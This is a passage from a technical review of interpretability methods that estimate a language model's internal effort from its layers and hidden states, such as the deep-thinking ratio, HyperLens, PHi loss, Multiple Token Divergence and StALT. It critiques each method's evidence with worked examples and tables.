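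When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning setting, its accuracy improved but its deep-thinking ratio fell. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each token needs less revision. That is plausible, but it means that a lower ratio can accompany more total computation, even when the model's parameters stay the same.

The choice of distance also matters. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting with two other measures: cosine distance, which compares the hidden states directly, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the relative entropy from surprisal theory.

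| Distance between layers | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

All three distances are reasonable measures of how far a layer is from the final result, but one of them reverses the conclusion on AIME. Chen and colleagues used the same threshold for all three even though the distances have different scales, so a better threshold might have helped the other two. But if researchers have to choose the distance and threshold by how well the result correlates with accuracy, that correlation is weaker evidence that the result measures effort.

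The ratio is more convincing as a practical tool. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios, and took a majority vote. They calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each answer, which let them abandon the other half early. GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% on AIME 2025 this way, generating about half as many tokens as a vote among all 48 answers, which scored 92.7%.

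Fifty tokens is less than 1% of an average answer in that test, and in the two printed answers, the opening mostly restates the problem. Using the whole answer gave 94.0%, so the extra tokens didn't help. The first 50 tokens may indicate how an answer will turn out, but they can't be used to measure how much work went into the rest of it. Calculating the ratio for every token would also take a lot of computation. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, applying the output matrix at every layer takes about 17 billion multiplications per token, roughly twice as many as running the model.

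### HyperLens

Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, argue that the logit lens is too coarse to reveal differences in effort. In their plot for Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens gives indistinguishable confidence curves for easy and hard programming tasks. They instead pass each hidden state through the model's own last *m* layers before applying the output matrix, which reduces to the logit lens when *m* = 0. In a model with 28 layers and *m* = 5, the hidden state after layer 10 skips layers 11 to 23 and goes through layers 24 to 28. These layers help to convert the hidden state into a form that suits the output matrix, so the method needs no training.

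Lu and colleagues define confidence, $C_i$, as the total probability of the top few tokens at layer $i$, averaged over the answer. They then add up the missing confidence to get the refinement area:

$$\Omega = \sum_{i \ge i_0} (1 - C_i)$$

The sum starts at layer $i_0$, where confidence starts to rise steadily. If confidence over five layers is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, then Ω is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0, or 1.55. If confidence rises faster, with values of 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, then Ω is 0.5.

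They tested eight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on an easy and a hard dataset in each of four fields. For programming, the easy set was CoNaLa, which asks for short pieces of Python, and the hard set was APPS, which asks for complete solutions to programming problems. With *m* = 5, Qwen2.5-7B had an Ω of 1.78 on CoNaLa and 3.05 on APPS. The hard set had the larger Ω in almost every comparison. In the exceptions, which were mostly in logic and general knowledge, the differences were small.

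These results show a consistent difference between the datasets, but they overstate the method's advantage over the logit lens. For each model, Lu and colleagues picked the value of *m* (1, 3 or 5) that gave the largest gap between easy and hard tasks, while the logit lens had only one setting. The largest gap was 2.0 with their method and 1.1 with the logit lens, but these gaps aren't on the same scale. On easy general-knowledge questions, for example, switching from the logit lens to *m* = 5 raised Llama3-8B's Ω from 1.00 to 2.99 and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 7.52 to 2.13. A fairer comparison would divide each gap by the variation between questions and choose *m* on separate data.

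Lu and colleagues also used Ω to study fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. After they fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the same four fields, accuracy fell on nearly every dataset. Ω usually fell too, which they call "blind confidence". But for Qwen2.5-7B, Ω rose in mathematics and programming because the model wrote little except formulas and code, leaving out the easy words in between.

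To account for this, they summed Ω over all the tokens in an answer instead of averaging it. The total fell in every case. On a set of logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B's total fell from 2,439 to 6 while its accuracy fell from 39% to 20%. A drop that large mainly reflects much shorter answers, which a token count would have shown. As with the deep-thinking ratio, the average and the total can change in opposite directions, and the idea of effort doesn't determine which is the right measure.

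### Entropy-Lens

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, calculated the output entropy of the logit-lens prediction at every layer. The resulting entropy profile shows how the effective number of candidates for the next token changes from layer to layer. If entropy rises from 1.1 to 2.3 nats, for example, that number goes from about 3 to about 10. They call a rise in entropy expansion and a fall pruning. To check this interpretation, they counted how many tokens it takes to cover 60% of the probability at each layer. Changes in this count had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy.

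Ali and colleagues' results matter for anyone who treats the entropy profile as a measure of effort, though they don't present it as one themselves. They had models continue short stories, count their words, or identify their main subject. A simple classifier could tell from the entropy profile which task the model was doing, with a score of 0.95 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did about as well at telling poems, scientific texts and chat logs apart.

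Layer-wise predictions depend heavily on the kind of text a model is writing. CoNaLa and APPS differ in difficulty, but also in the length and style of their questions and answers, so some of the gap between 1.78 and 3.05 may come from format. Comparing easy and hard problems from a single source, such as the lowest and highest levels of one mathematics benchmark, would reduce the effect of format.

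Low entropy in an early layer also doesn't mean the model has settled on an answer. In Llama models, entropy starts low, rises to a long plateau, and falls near the end. Ali and colleagues tested how much the rises matter by skipping layers while models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In most of the Gemma models, skipping layers where entropy rose did more damage than skipping layers where it fell, though one model showed the opposite. A layer can therefore be necessary for accurate answers even if it makes the prediction less certain.

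### Different measures of the same layers

The three methods can disagree even when applied to the same predictions. Suppose a 10-layer model is about to name the capital of Illinois, and the only candidates are Springfield and Chicago. The table shows three ways its prediction could develop across the layers. Confidence is the probability of the top token, and Ω includes all 10 layers.

| Prediction | Settling layer | Ω | Entropy at each layer |
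|---|---|---|---|
| Springfield at 0.95 throughout | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Chicago at 0.95 up to layer 8, then Springfield at 0.95 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Springfield and Chicago at 0.5 each throughout | 1 | 5.0 | 0.69 |

In the second case, the model switches from one confident answer to another. The settling layer reflects this, but Ω and entropy don't, because neither depends on which token is most likely. In the third case, the prediction never changes, yet Ω is ten times as high as in the first case.

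The third case is a serious problem for Ω as a measure of effort. If a model's final predictions are less certain on hard tasks, Ω will tend to be higher on them even if the layers do nothing different. The final layer's output entropy would also be higher on those tasks. Measuring the difference between each layer's confidence and the last layer's would remove this effect. In the third case, these differences sum to 0.

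These differences help explain why Lu and colleagues report that the logit lens can't separate easy tasks from hard ones, while Chen and colleagues report success with the same lens. One team uses it to measure confidence and the other to measure distance from the final prediction. Lu and colleagues' claim is also too strong. It fits their plot of Qwen2.5-7B on programming tasks, but across all their models, hard tasks usually had a larger Ω with the logit lens too.

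The more important difference is that Lu and colleagues compare datasets by difficulty and find more effort on harder ones, while Chen and colleagues compare sampled answers by correctness and find more effort in correct ones. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so the two findings seem to conflict. They can both be true if harder questions take more effort and, on any given question, the answers with more effort are more often right.

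| Question | Deep-thinking ratio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, less effort | 0.10 | 80% |
| Easy, more effort | 0.15 | 90% |
| Hard, less effort | 0.20 | 30% |
| Hard, more effort | 0.25 | 50% |

In this invented example, extra effort helps on both questions, but the overall correlation between the ratio and accuracy is negative. Chen and colleagues describe sorting sampled answers into bins but don't mention separating them by question. If the bins mixed questions, the positive correlations they report could partly reflect a higher ratio on easier questions, the opposite of what a measure of effort should show. Comparing each question's average ratio with how often the model answers it correctly would show whether the ratio is higher on easier questions.

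Late settling doesn't always go with correct predictions either. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct next token from layer to layer in 2,500 existing sentences, mostly from news, scientific writing, stories and tweets. When the correct token rose sharply only in the last quarter of the layers, Qwen3-0.6B's final prediction was wrong 86.1% of the time, even with some credit for synonyms.

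This doesn't directly contradict Chen and colleagues, who studied tokens that much larger models had generated themselves. Many words in ordinary text are unpredictable, and the correct token may move up the ranking in later layers without ever reaching first place. Rathi also used these ranks to build a score that predicted errors better than the final probability did. But computing the score requires knowing the correct token in advance, so it can't warn a user about an error.

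### Do the layers follow human effort?

Human response times provide an outside standard for these measures, although a number can predict human effort without measuring the model's. Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models and two vision models on tasks including recalling capital cities and deciding whether a whale is a fish. In many of these tasks, a tempting wrong answer competes with the right one. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the two:

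$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{tempting})$$

One measure, "time to decision", is the first layer from which the model favors the correct answer through to the last layer. Another, "change of mind", is the model's strongest preference for the tempting answer at any layer, minus any preference for it that remains at the last layer. If Δ over five layers is −0.5, −2.0, −1.0, 0.8 and 1.5, the time to decision is 4 and the change of mind is 2.0. Unlike the settling depth in the deep-thinking ratio, time to decision doesn't count an early preference that later disappears.

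Both measures were generally higher when there was a tempting wrong answer, but change of mind was not higher on logic problems or on sentences that contradict gender stereotypes. The largest models reached their decisions earliest, as one would expect if the questions were easier for them.

Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people. They recorded every keystroke as 56 people typed the names of capitals, and they took mouse movements from an earlier study in which 108 people classified animals. For each model, they started with a regression with four final-layer measures, including output entropy and the probability of the correct answer, and added one layer-wise measure at a time.

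Many of these additions improved the predictions of human accuracy, response time or hesitation, including when the starting measures came from a middle layer. This is the best evidence here that the changes from layer to layer contain information that the final prediction lacks. But the pattern spans many combinations of model, measure and human response, and plenty of them explained almost nothing. The result doesn't identify one layer-wise measure that works in every case.

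The evidence from reading is more detailed but weaker. Riccio and Maturo define a word's resolution depth as the average position at which its surprisal changes. If $s_i$ is the surprisal after layer $i$ of $L$, and $s_0$ is the surprisal before the first layer, then

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac{1}{2}}{L}$$

In a model with four layers, a word's surprisal might go from 10 to 6, 5, 5 and 2. The changes are 4, 1, 0 and 3, at depths of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so D is 3.5/8, or 0.44. A word whose surprisal falls only in the last layers has a D close to 1.

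Riccio and Maturo used the tuned lens to test ten models on eight collections of English reading times. People read words with a higher D more slowly than equally surprising words with a lower D, and they also read the next word more slowly. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the layers, which suggests that the timing of the changes matters and not just their size.

However, D improved the predictions by only about 2% as much as surprisal did. The improvement varied so much between collections that its estimated average for a typical collection wasn't significantly different from zero. With the logit lens, the improvement disappeared once the researchers excluded the reading taken before the first layer and took their other layer-wise measures from the same lens.

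Simpler measures of settling did worse. Riccio and Maturo tried the layer after which the top token no longer changes, and the layer after which surprisal stays close to its final value. Neither improved the predictions. These definitions of settling aren't identical to the one used in the deep-thinking ratio, but they have the same weakness, since each reduces a whole trajectory to a single layer.

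The studies also disagree about which words settle late. Rathi found that conjunctions settled around layer 22 of 28 and proper nouns around layer 28, and function words also settle early in Chen and colleagues' example. Riccio and Maturo compared words with similar surprisal and found that those that settled late were more often function words. The results probably differ because names are usually more surprising than conjunctions. Part of the apparent difference in settling depth may therefore be a difference in surprisal, which can be computed from the last layer alone.

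According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) found that surprisal from shallow layers best predicts fast human responses, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word. Surprisal from deeper layers better predicts slower responses, such as a brain response called the N400. This suggests that the order of the layers roughly matches the order of human processing. But the finding is about which layer to use for a whole dataset, so it doesn't measure how much work a model does on one input.

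Riccio and Maturo propose an experiment that would separate effort from predictability more directly, in which the computation a prediction needs varies while its final probability stays the same. They have human readers in mind, but the same design would work for models. For example, a model that can add may be equally certain of 800,004 whether it calculates the number or copies it. If settling depth measures effort, it should be greater when the model calculates the number, and the difference should grow with the number of carries.

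## What can be measured in the hidden states themselves?

A lens extracts only next-token predictions from each layer, but a hidden state may also contain information that matters only for much later tokens. Several groups have therefore measured the hidden states directly, or compared the full model with a small predictor that starts from the same states.

### How predictable is the next hidden state?

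Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, estimate how much new information a model stores at each token. They insert an extra layer, the PHi layer (short for "prediction of hidden states"), between a model's lower and upper layers. An encoder turns the hidden state $h_t$ into a probability distribution over a code $z_t$. A decoder rebuilds the hidden state from a sample of that code, and the upper layers receive only the rebuilt version. A third part, the prior, predicts the code from earlier codes alone. The PHi loss is the relative entropy between the encoder's distribution and the prior's:

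$$L_{\text{PHi}}(t) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\big)$$

If the code were a single number and both distributions were bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the loss would be 0 when their centers coincided and 2 nats when the centers were 2 apart.

Training minimizes the sum of this loss and the next-token surprisal. Storing information raises the loss, so it can reduce the sum only if the information helps to predict later tokens. Noise scores low because a random token, though hard to predict, doesn't help to predict the tokens after it, so the model learns to leave it out of the code. Memorized text also scores low, because a few tokens identify the passage and the remaining codes can be predicted from the earlier ones. The loss stays high only when the model keeps storing new information that helps to predict later tokens.

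Herrmann and colleagues tested this with probabilistic finite automata, which are small machines that move at random between states and emit a token with each move. Some sequences came from one of ten automata used throughout training. Others came from a new automaton, so the model had to infer the rules from the examples in its context. The rest were either memorized or random. In both a 12-layer transformer and a recurrent network, PHi loss was clearly higher for the unfamiliar automata than for the other three tasks, while next-token loss was highest for the random sequences.

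The complexity of an automaton can be stated exactly, as the number of bits needed to write it down. With $n$ states, $m$ possible moves and $v$ tokens chosen from a vocabulary of $V$, it is

$$C = \log_2\binom{V}{v} + m\,(2\log_2 n + \log_2 v)$$

Describing the moves of an automaton with 8 states, 16 moves and 8 tokens takes 144 bits, plus the bits that specify which tokens it uses. PHi loss had a partial correlation of 0.37 with complexity among unfamiliar automata, after controlling for next-token loss.

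The result for a real language model is much weaker. Herrmann and colleagues froze Llama 3.2 3B and trained only an added PHi layer. On MATH, a set of math problems with five difficulty levels, the partial correlation between PHi loss and difficulty was 0.079, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The layer's position also matters. Near the bottom of the model, almost no information passed through the layer, so PHi loss was low and the model's predictions were poor. The researchers used positions after layers 18 to 24, where unfamiliar fiction and private code had higher PHi loss than multiplication tables, software licenses and shuffled words.

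A more basic problem is that PHi loss can be high even when the model has nothing to work out. It rose when random sequences appeared twice in the same text, because the model had to store the first copy to reproduce it. The loss therefore measures how much a model retains for later. It tracks the model's processing from token to token, but only at one depth, so it misses anything the model computes above the PHi layer.

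### A shallow predictor beside the full model

*Multiple Token Divergence* replaces the inserted layer with a comparison of two predictions. Some recent models include a small module that speeds up text generation by predicting one token further ahead. The module takes the full model's final hidden states for the earlier tokens and the embedding of the current token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer, and passes them through a single transformer block. If the module gives the same next-token prediction as the full model, the full model's layers added little at that position.

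Multiple Token Divergence (MTD) is the relative entropy between the full model's distribution $\pi_t$ and the module's distribution $\pi'_t$:

$$\text{MTD}(t) = \sum_v \pi_t(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(v)}{\pi'_t(v)}$$

The earlier example with random, calculated and copied digits shows how this differs from perplexity. Suppose the module can copy but can't add, and that both predictors divide any remaining probability evenly among the other nine digits.

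| Next digit | Full model's probability | Module's probability | Surprisal | MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Part of a sum's answer | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.22 |
| Copied from the line above | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

Unlike surprisal, MTD separates the sum from the copy, although real modules won't divide tasks so neatly. A rare fact could also produce a large divergence if the module hasn't learned it, even though the full model only has to recall it. Because the module starts from the full model's earlier hidden states, MTD leaves out work the model did in advance. If the model works out the whole sum while processing the equals sign, the later digits may have a low MTD.

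Access to the current token is essential. A model might learn two kinds of text, one made of random tokens and one that repeats a single token. Telling them apart takes one bit of information, but it can shift the prediction from an even spread over 32,000 tokens to near certainty, a divergence of about 15 bits. A module without access to the current token can't account for this shift. In tests on small models, MTD without that access was high for both familiar and unfamiliar automata. With access, it was high only for unfamiliar automata and stayed low for copying, and its partial correlation with automaton complexity was 0.524.

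For larger models, the researchers used MiMo-7B, a Xiaomi model with a built-in module, and Mistral-7B, for which they trained modules of one, two and three blocks. The table shows results on MATH. The correlations control for surprisal, and the last two rows show how often each rule picked the correct answer over an incorrect one.

| | MiMo-7B | Mistral-7B, one block | Mistral-7B, three blocks |
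|---|---|---|---|
| Average MTD | 0.469 | 0.553 | 0.429 |
| Correlation with difficulty, supplied solutions | 0.162 | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| Correlation with difficulty, model's own solutions | 0.199 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| Correct answer has lower MTD | 67.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| Correct answer has lower surprisal | 73.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |

MTD rose with difficulty in every case, as a measure of effort should, although average surprisal fell. But the relation is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation at best and about 0.2% for Mistral's own solutions. On MiMo's supplied solutions, surprisal was more strongly correlated with difficulty than MTD was (−0.249 compared with 0.179, before any controls). MTD also depends on the size of the module. Mistral's average MTD was 29% higher with the smallest module than with the largest, though Mistral itself was unchanged. The correlations with difficulty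 hardly changed.

The results for correctness are harder to interpret. Correct answers had lower MTD in paired comparisons of answers to the same problem, so differences between problems can't explain the result. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the text matches the paired results. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, Herrmann and colleagues found that correct answers had *higher* PHi loss, and the deep-thinking ratio was also usually higher for correct answers. *Multiple Token Divergence* suggests that some models tend to overcomplicate their reasoning and others to oversimplify it. If so, how well a measure predicts correctness is weak evidence of whether it measures effort.

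The researchers also tried biasing MiMo toward tokens that the full model favors more than the module does. A slight bias improved its short stories, as judged by another language model, but early experiments showed no clear benefit for reasoning.

At each token, MTD compares the module's prediction with the full model's, but it doesn't record what happens between them. It therefore can't distinguish a prediction that changed gradually over 30 layers from one that changed in the last two.

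### Movement across layers and generated tokens

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, follow hidden states in both directions at once. If $h_t^l$ is the hidden state at token $t$ and layer $l$, the change from the previous token and the change from the previous layer are

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l] = \lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l] = \lVert h_t^l - h_t^{l-1}\rVert$$

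Their score, StALT, averages the change between tokens and gives more weight to layers that change the hidden state a lot:

$$s_t = \sum_{l} w_{t,l}\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l], \qquad \text{StALT} = \text{average of } s_t \text{ over the answer, from the second token on}$$

The weights $w_{t,l}$ come from a softmax over the layer changes at token $t$. Suppose a model has two layers. Their layer changes are 2 and 5, and their changes since the previous token are 10 and 30. The weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, so this token contributes about $0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 30 = 29$.

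For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, putting all the softmax weight on the layer with the largest change left the results practically unchanged. StALT therefore mostly measures the change at one layer per token.

Furuya and Tanimura tested whether StALT is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in five reasoning models and two models without reasoning training. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for MATH-500. For length and entropy, lower values count as a sign of correctness.

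| Model | StALT | Answer length | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (no reasoning training) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (no reasoning training) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

StALT predicted correctness about as well as token count in the reasoning models and much worse in the other two. It still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B answers of similar length, so it isn't just a substitute for length. But each AUC compares answers to different questions, so, as with the deep-thinking ratio, the result could partly reflect higher scores on easier questions.

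The sign of the perplexity score is probably reversed here. Perplexity's AUCs for the three Qwen3 models are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.40, which are worse than chance and exactly 1 minus the AUCs for output entropy (0.65, 0.64 and 0.60). With the sign corrected, perplexity would match output entropy but still do worse than StALT.

A similar problem affects Furuya and Tanimura's claim that the size of the movement matters more than its direction. They replaced distance with cosine similarity, which compares only directions. The AUCs for movement between tokens then fell to 0.16–0.19 for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. But cosine similarity is lower when direction changes more. If they didn't reverse the score, hidden states changed direction more in correct answers, and using that change as the score would give AUCs of 0.81–0.84, about the same as StALT's.

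Their interventions are more informative about effort than the predictions of correctness. On mathematics problems with whole-number answers, StALT was lowest for the base version of Qwen3-4B, higher for the reasoning-trained version with thinking mode off, and highest with it on. Giving the model part or all of a worked solution lowered StALT for both correct and wrong answers. With a full solution, the overall average still recovered, because more answers were correct and correct answers have higher StALT. Fine-tuning the model on solutions to the same problems also lowered StALT, while accuracy rose slightly.

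The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. StALT was highest with thinking mode off, and turning it on brought StALT back to the base model's level while nearly tripling the length of the answers. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that tokens spent recalling facts dilute the average, which is plausible, but they proposed this after seeing the result. The result also means that StALT can fall when a model generates far more text and answers more accurately. StALT is a process measure across both layers and tokens, but the final score is an average, so it doesn't show when the movement happened.

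### Turns in the path and human reading times

Distance between hidden states can also have a different meaning for human readers. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* measures how far a hidden state lands from where the previous few were heading. It fits a straight line to the hidden states of the last three words, extends the line by one step, and takes the distance to the actual hidden state:

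$$\text{error}_t = \lVert h_t - \hat h_t\rVert, \qquad \hat h_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(4h_{t-1} + h_{t-2} - 2h_{t-3})$$

If hidden states were single numbers and the last three were 1, 2 and 3, the prediction would be 4. An actual value of 4.5 would give an error of 0.5, and a value of 0 would give an error of 4.

The main analysis used layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and reading times from Natural Stories. Extrapolation error had a correlation of only 0.044 with surprisal. Compared with words low on both measures, words high only in surprisal took about 4% longer to read, and words high only in extrapolation error took about 0.8% longer, a small but reliable effect. The original release of Natural Stories had an alignment error that the paper doesn't mention when describing its data, so the delays may belong to neighboring words.

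A second test used 24 misleading sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", with reading times from more than 2,000 people. Adding extrapolation error to a regression with surprisal improved AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra predictors, by 10.7 for GPT-2 Small, 1.6 for GPT-2 Medium and 13.1 for GPT-2 Large. The paper states that a three-word window consistently worked best at layer 6, but for GPT-2 Small, a five-word window gave no improvement and a seven-word window improved AIC by 31.4. With only 24 sentences, this variation could easily be noise. On Natural Stories, the improvement was 2.5 for GPT-2 Small and 67.0 for Pythia-160M, a model of similar size.

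The paper also tested the plain distance between the hidden states of consecutive words, the same kind of change that StALT measures between tokens. A larger distance in GPT-2 was associated with faster reading once the regression included extrapolation error, but in Pythia it was associated with slower reading. This distance is therefore not a consistent sign of difficulty, at least for people.

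Extrapolation error tracks how hidden states change from word to word at a single layer. But the paper treats it as a measure of human effort and argues that the model computes each prediction from the full context, without relying on the recent direction of its hidden states. A sharp change in direction therefore need not require extra effort from the model.

### Changing the presentation but not the problem

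All these measures are hard to validate because harder problems usually differ in format too. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) avoids much of this confound with CogLoadBench, a benchmark that keeps the problem fixed and changes only how the prompt presents it. This change corresponds to extraneous load in Cognitive Load Theory.

The benchmark has three kinds of task: arithmetic word problems, chains of facts in which one substance turns into another, and analogies that follow a hidden rule. A typical chain runs "Lutu becomes Nogu" and "Nogu becomes Yomubu", and the model has to say what the chain started with. Gupta and colleagues generated 200 problems for each task and each of five factors. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

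| Factor | Change to the prompt | Arithmetic | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor quantity | 49 irrelevant problems added (19 for analogies) | −14.0 | −14.7 | −37.2 |
| Distractor similarity | Irrelevant problems made to resemble the target | −8.1 | +4.0 | −31.3 |
| Task interference | Model must also count the word "the" | −6.1 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| Discontinuity | Statements from all problems shuffled together | −34.4 | −14.2 | −31.2 |
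| Underspecification | Part of the target left for the model to infer | −7.9 | −36.9 | −11.3 |

Shuffling is the most striking case because it lowers accuracy by 14 to 34 points without adding any words. Some changes to the presentation also change the problem, though. Underspecified analogies hide all but one of the example answers, which makes the prompt less clear and also removes evidence about the rule.

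### The Extraneous Load Score

The Extraneous Load Score (ELS) is a classifier's estimate of whether a prompt is the harder-to-follow version of a problem. The model processes the prompt once, without generating an answer, and software calculates 30 features from its hidden states:

- Five features measure the average length of the hidden states.
- Eleven measure how concentrated or spread out the activity is. One of them, effective rank, is $(\sum_i s_i)^2 / \sum_i s_i^2$, where the $s_i$ are the strengths of the independent directions in which the hidden states vary. Three equally strong directions give 3, and a single direction gives 1.
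- Twelve measure how much the average hidden state turns or moves from one layer to the next.
- Two measure how closely the average hidden state of the context aligns with that of the question.

Gupta and colleagues feed these features into a small neural network with about 4,100 parameters, trained separately for each language model. Its training labels are 0 for the low-load version of a problem and 1 for the high-load version. They test it on problems that were not in its training data. The table shows the AUC for telling the two versions apart.

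| Factor | ELS | Classifier on last token's hidden states | Output entropy | Gap between top two scores | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor quantity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.537 | 1.000 |
| Distractor similarity | 0.924 | 0.777 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.488 |
| Task interference | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.623 | 0.583 | 0.787 |
| Discontinuity | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.606 | 0.603 | 0.500 |
| Underspecification | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.545 | 0.544 | 0.487 |

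Output entropy barely beat guessing on most factors, but the comparison is uneven because the ELS, unlike output entropy, was trained on labeled examples of these factors. The other trained classifier matched the ELS on three of the five factors, which suggests that much of the ELS's advantage comes from training on hidden states rather than from the choice of features.

The result is also weaker evidence about Shang and colleagues' proxies than it might seem, because Gupta and colleagues don't test attention entropy or perplexity in the main text or the appendix. They cite Shang and colleagues as users of coarse measures of load, but their own entropy baseline is the average output entropy over generated tokens. CogLoadBench would suit a test of these two measures well. Prompt length gives no useful information about similarity, discontinuity or underspecification, so any rise in attention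 entropy on those factors would be hard to attribute to length.

The twelve features that compare consecutive layers track change from one layer to the next, while most of the others describe the state of the layers. Used alone, the layer-to-layer features reached an AUC of 0.819 on similarity, compared with 0.689 for the spread features. On underspecification, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.591 and 0.602. The ELS as a whole is best described as a summary of how the model processed the prompt. It averages over tokens and stops before the answer begins, so it can't measure how much work goes into generating the answer.

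### Load, or a recognizable kind of prompt?

A classifier can tell two sets of prompts apart without measuring how much they burden the model. For example, a prompt that asks for a word count contains an extra instruction, and the ELS might detect only that instruction's effect on the hidden states. To test for this, Gupta and colleagues left one factor out of the training data and then added a few matched pairs for that factor.

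| Factor left out | No pairs | 4 pairs | 16 pairs | Included in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity | 0.579 | 0.755 | 0.870 | 0.933 |
| Interference | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Discontinuity | 0.754 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Underspecification | 0.470 | 0.539 | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Average | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.897 | 0.930 |

Without distractor quantity, the average for an unseen factor is only 0.565. Performance on interference rises from slightly worse than guessing to almost perfect after four pairs, which looks more like learning to recognize a new kind of prompt than recalibrating a general measure of load. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the factors don't share a single direction in the hidden states.

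The labels come from the design of the prompts, not from their effect on the model. Similar distractors count as high load for chains of facts, although accuracy improved by 4 points. Remembering three words while doing arithmetic also counts as high load, although Llama-3.1-8B solved 14.5 points more of the problems in that condition. To link the features to actual harm, Gupta and colleagues trained a second version of the score to predict drops in accuracy. On problems not used in training, it ranked 86.8% of pairs of conditions correctly by severity, compared with 70.6% for the original score.

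The ELS isn't meant to respond to a problem's difficulty, and it hardly does. In one test, the researchers made arithmetic problems harder by replacing quantities such as "63 stickers" with "7 boxes of 9 stickers each". Accuracy fell by 16.9 points, but the score moved by only 6.1% of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts. With harder analogies, accuracy fell by 56.6 points and the score moved 6.2% in the other direction. This is useful for finding badly organized prompts, but it means the ELS can't serve as a general measure of internal effort, which should rise when a model has to do more multiplication.

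In the last test, Gupta and colleagues found the direction in the hidden states that predicted greater harm from presentation, then weakened it while the model processed the prompt. They used questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, surrounded by distracting text. Answer quality, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by an average of 0.42 points, whereas weakening a random direction lowered it by 0.03. For contracts with many distractors, the gains were 0.42 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.87 for Qwen3-32B, each with a standard error almost as large as the gain. The distractors had lowered those models' scores by 29 and 26 points, so weakening the direction recovered at most a few percent of the loss.

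## Do process measures carry over from one model to another?

Comparing models by process measures raises some of the same problems as comparing them by attention entropy or perplexity. Chen and colleagues warn that the deep-thinking ratio may not be comparable between models, because it changed with the reasoning setting even within GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the other measures need new settings or newly trained parts for each model.

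| Measure | What a new model needs | What the measure uses |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | A distance threshold and a depth fraction | Next-token predictions |
| HyperLens | A number of final layers to reuse (the focal depth) and a starting layer | Next-token predictions |
| Resolution depth | A trained tuned lens | Surprisal at each layer |
| PHi loss | A trained extra layer and a position for it | Codes for hidden states |
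| Multiple Token Divergence | A trained prediction module | Next-token predictions |
| StALT | No training | Distances between hidden states |
| Extraneous Load Score | A trained classifier | Features of hidden states |

### Settings can reverse a comparison

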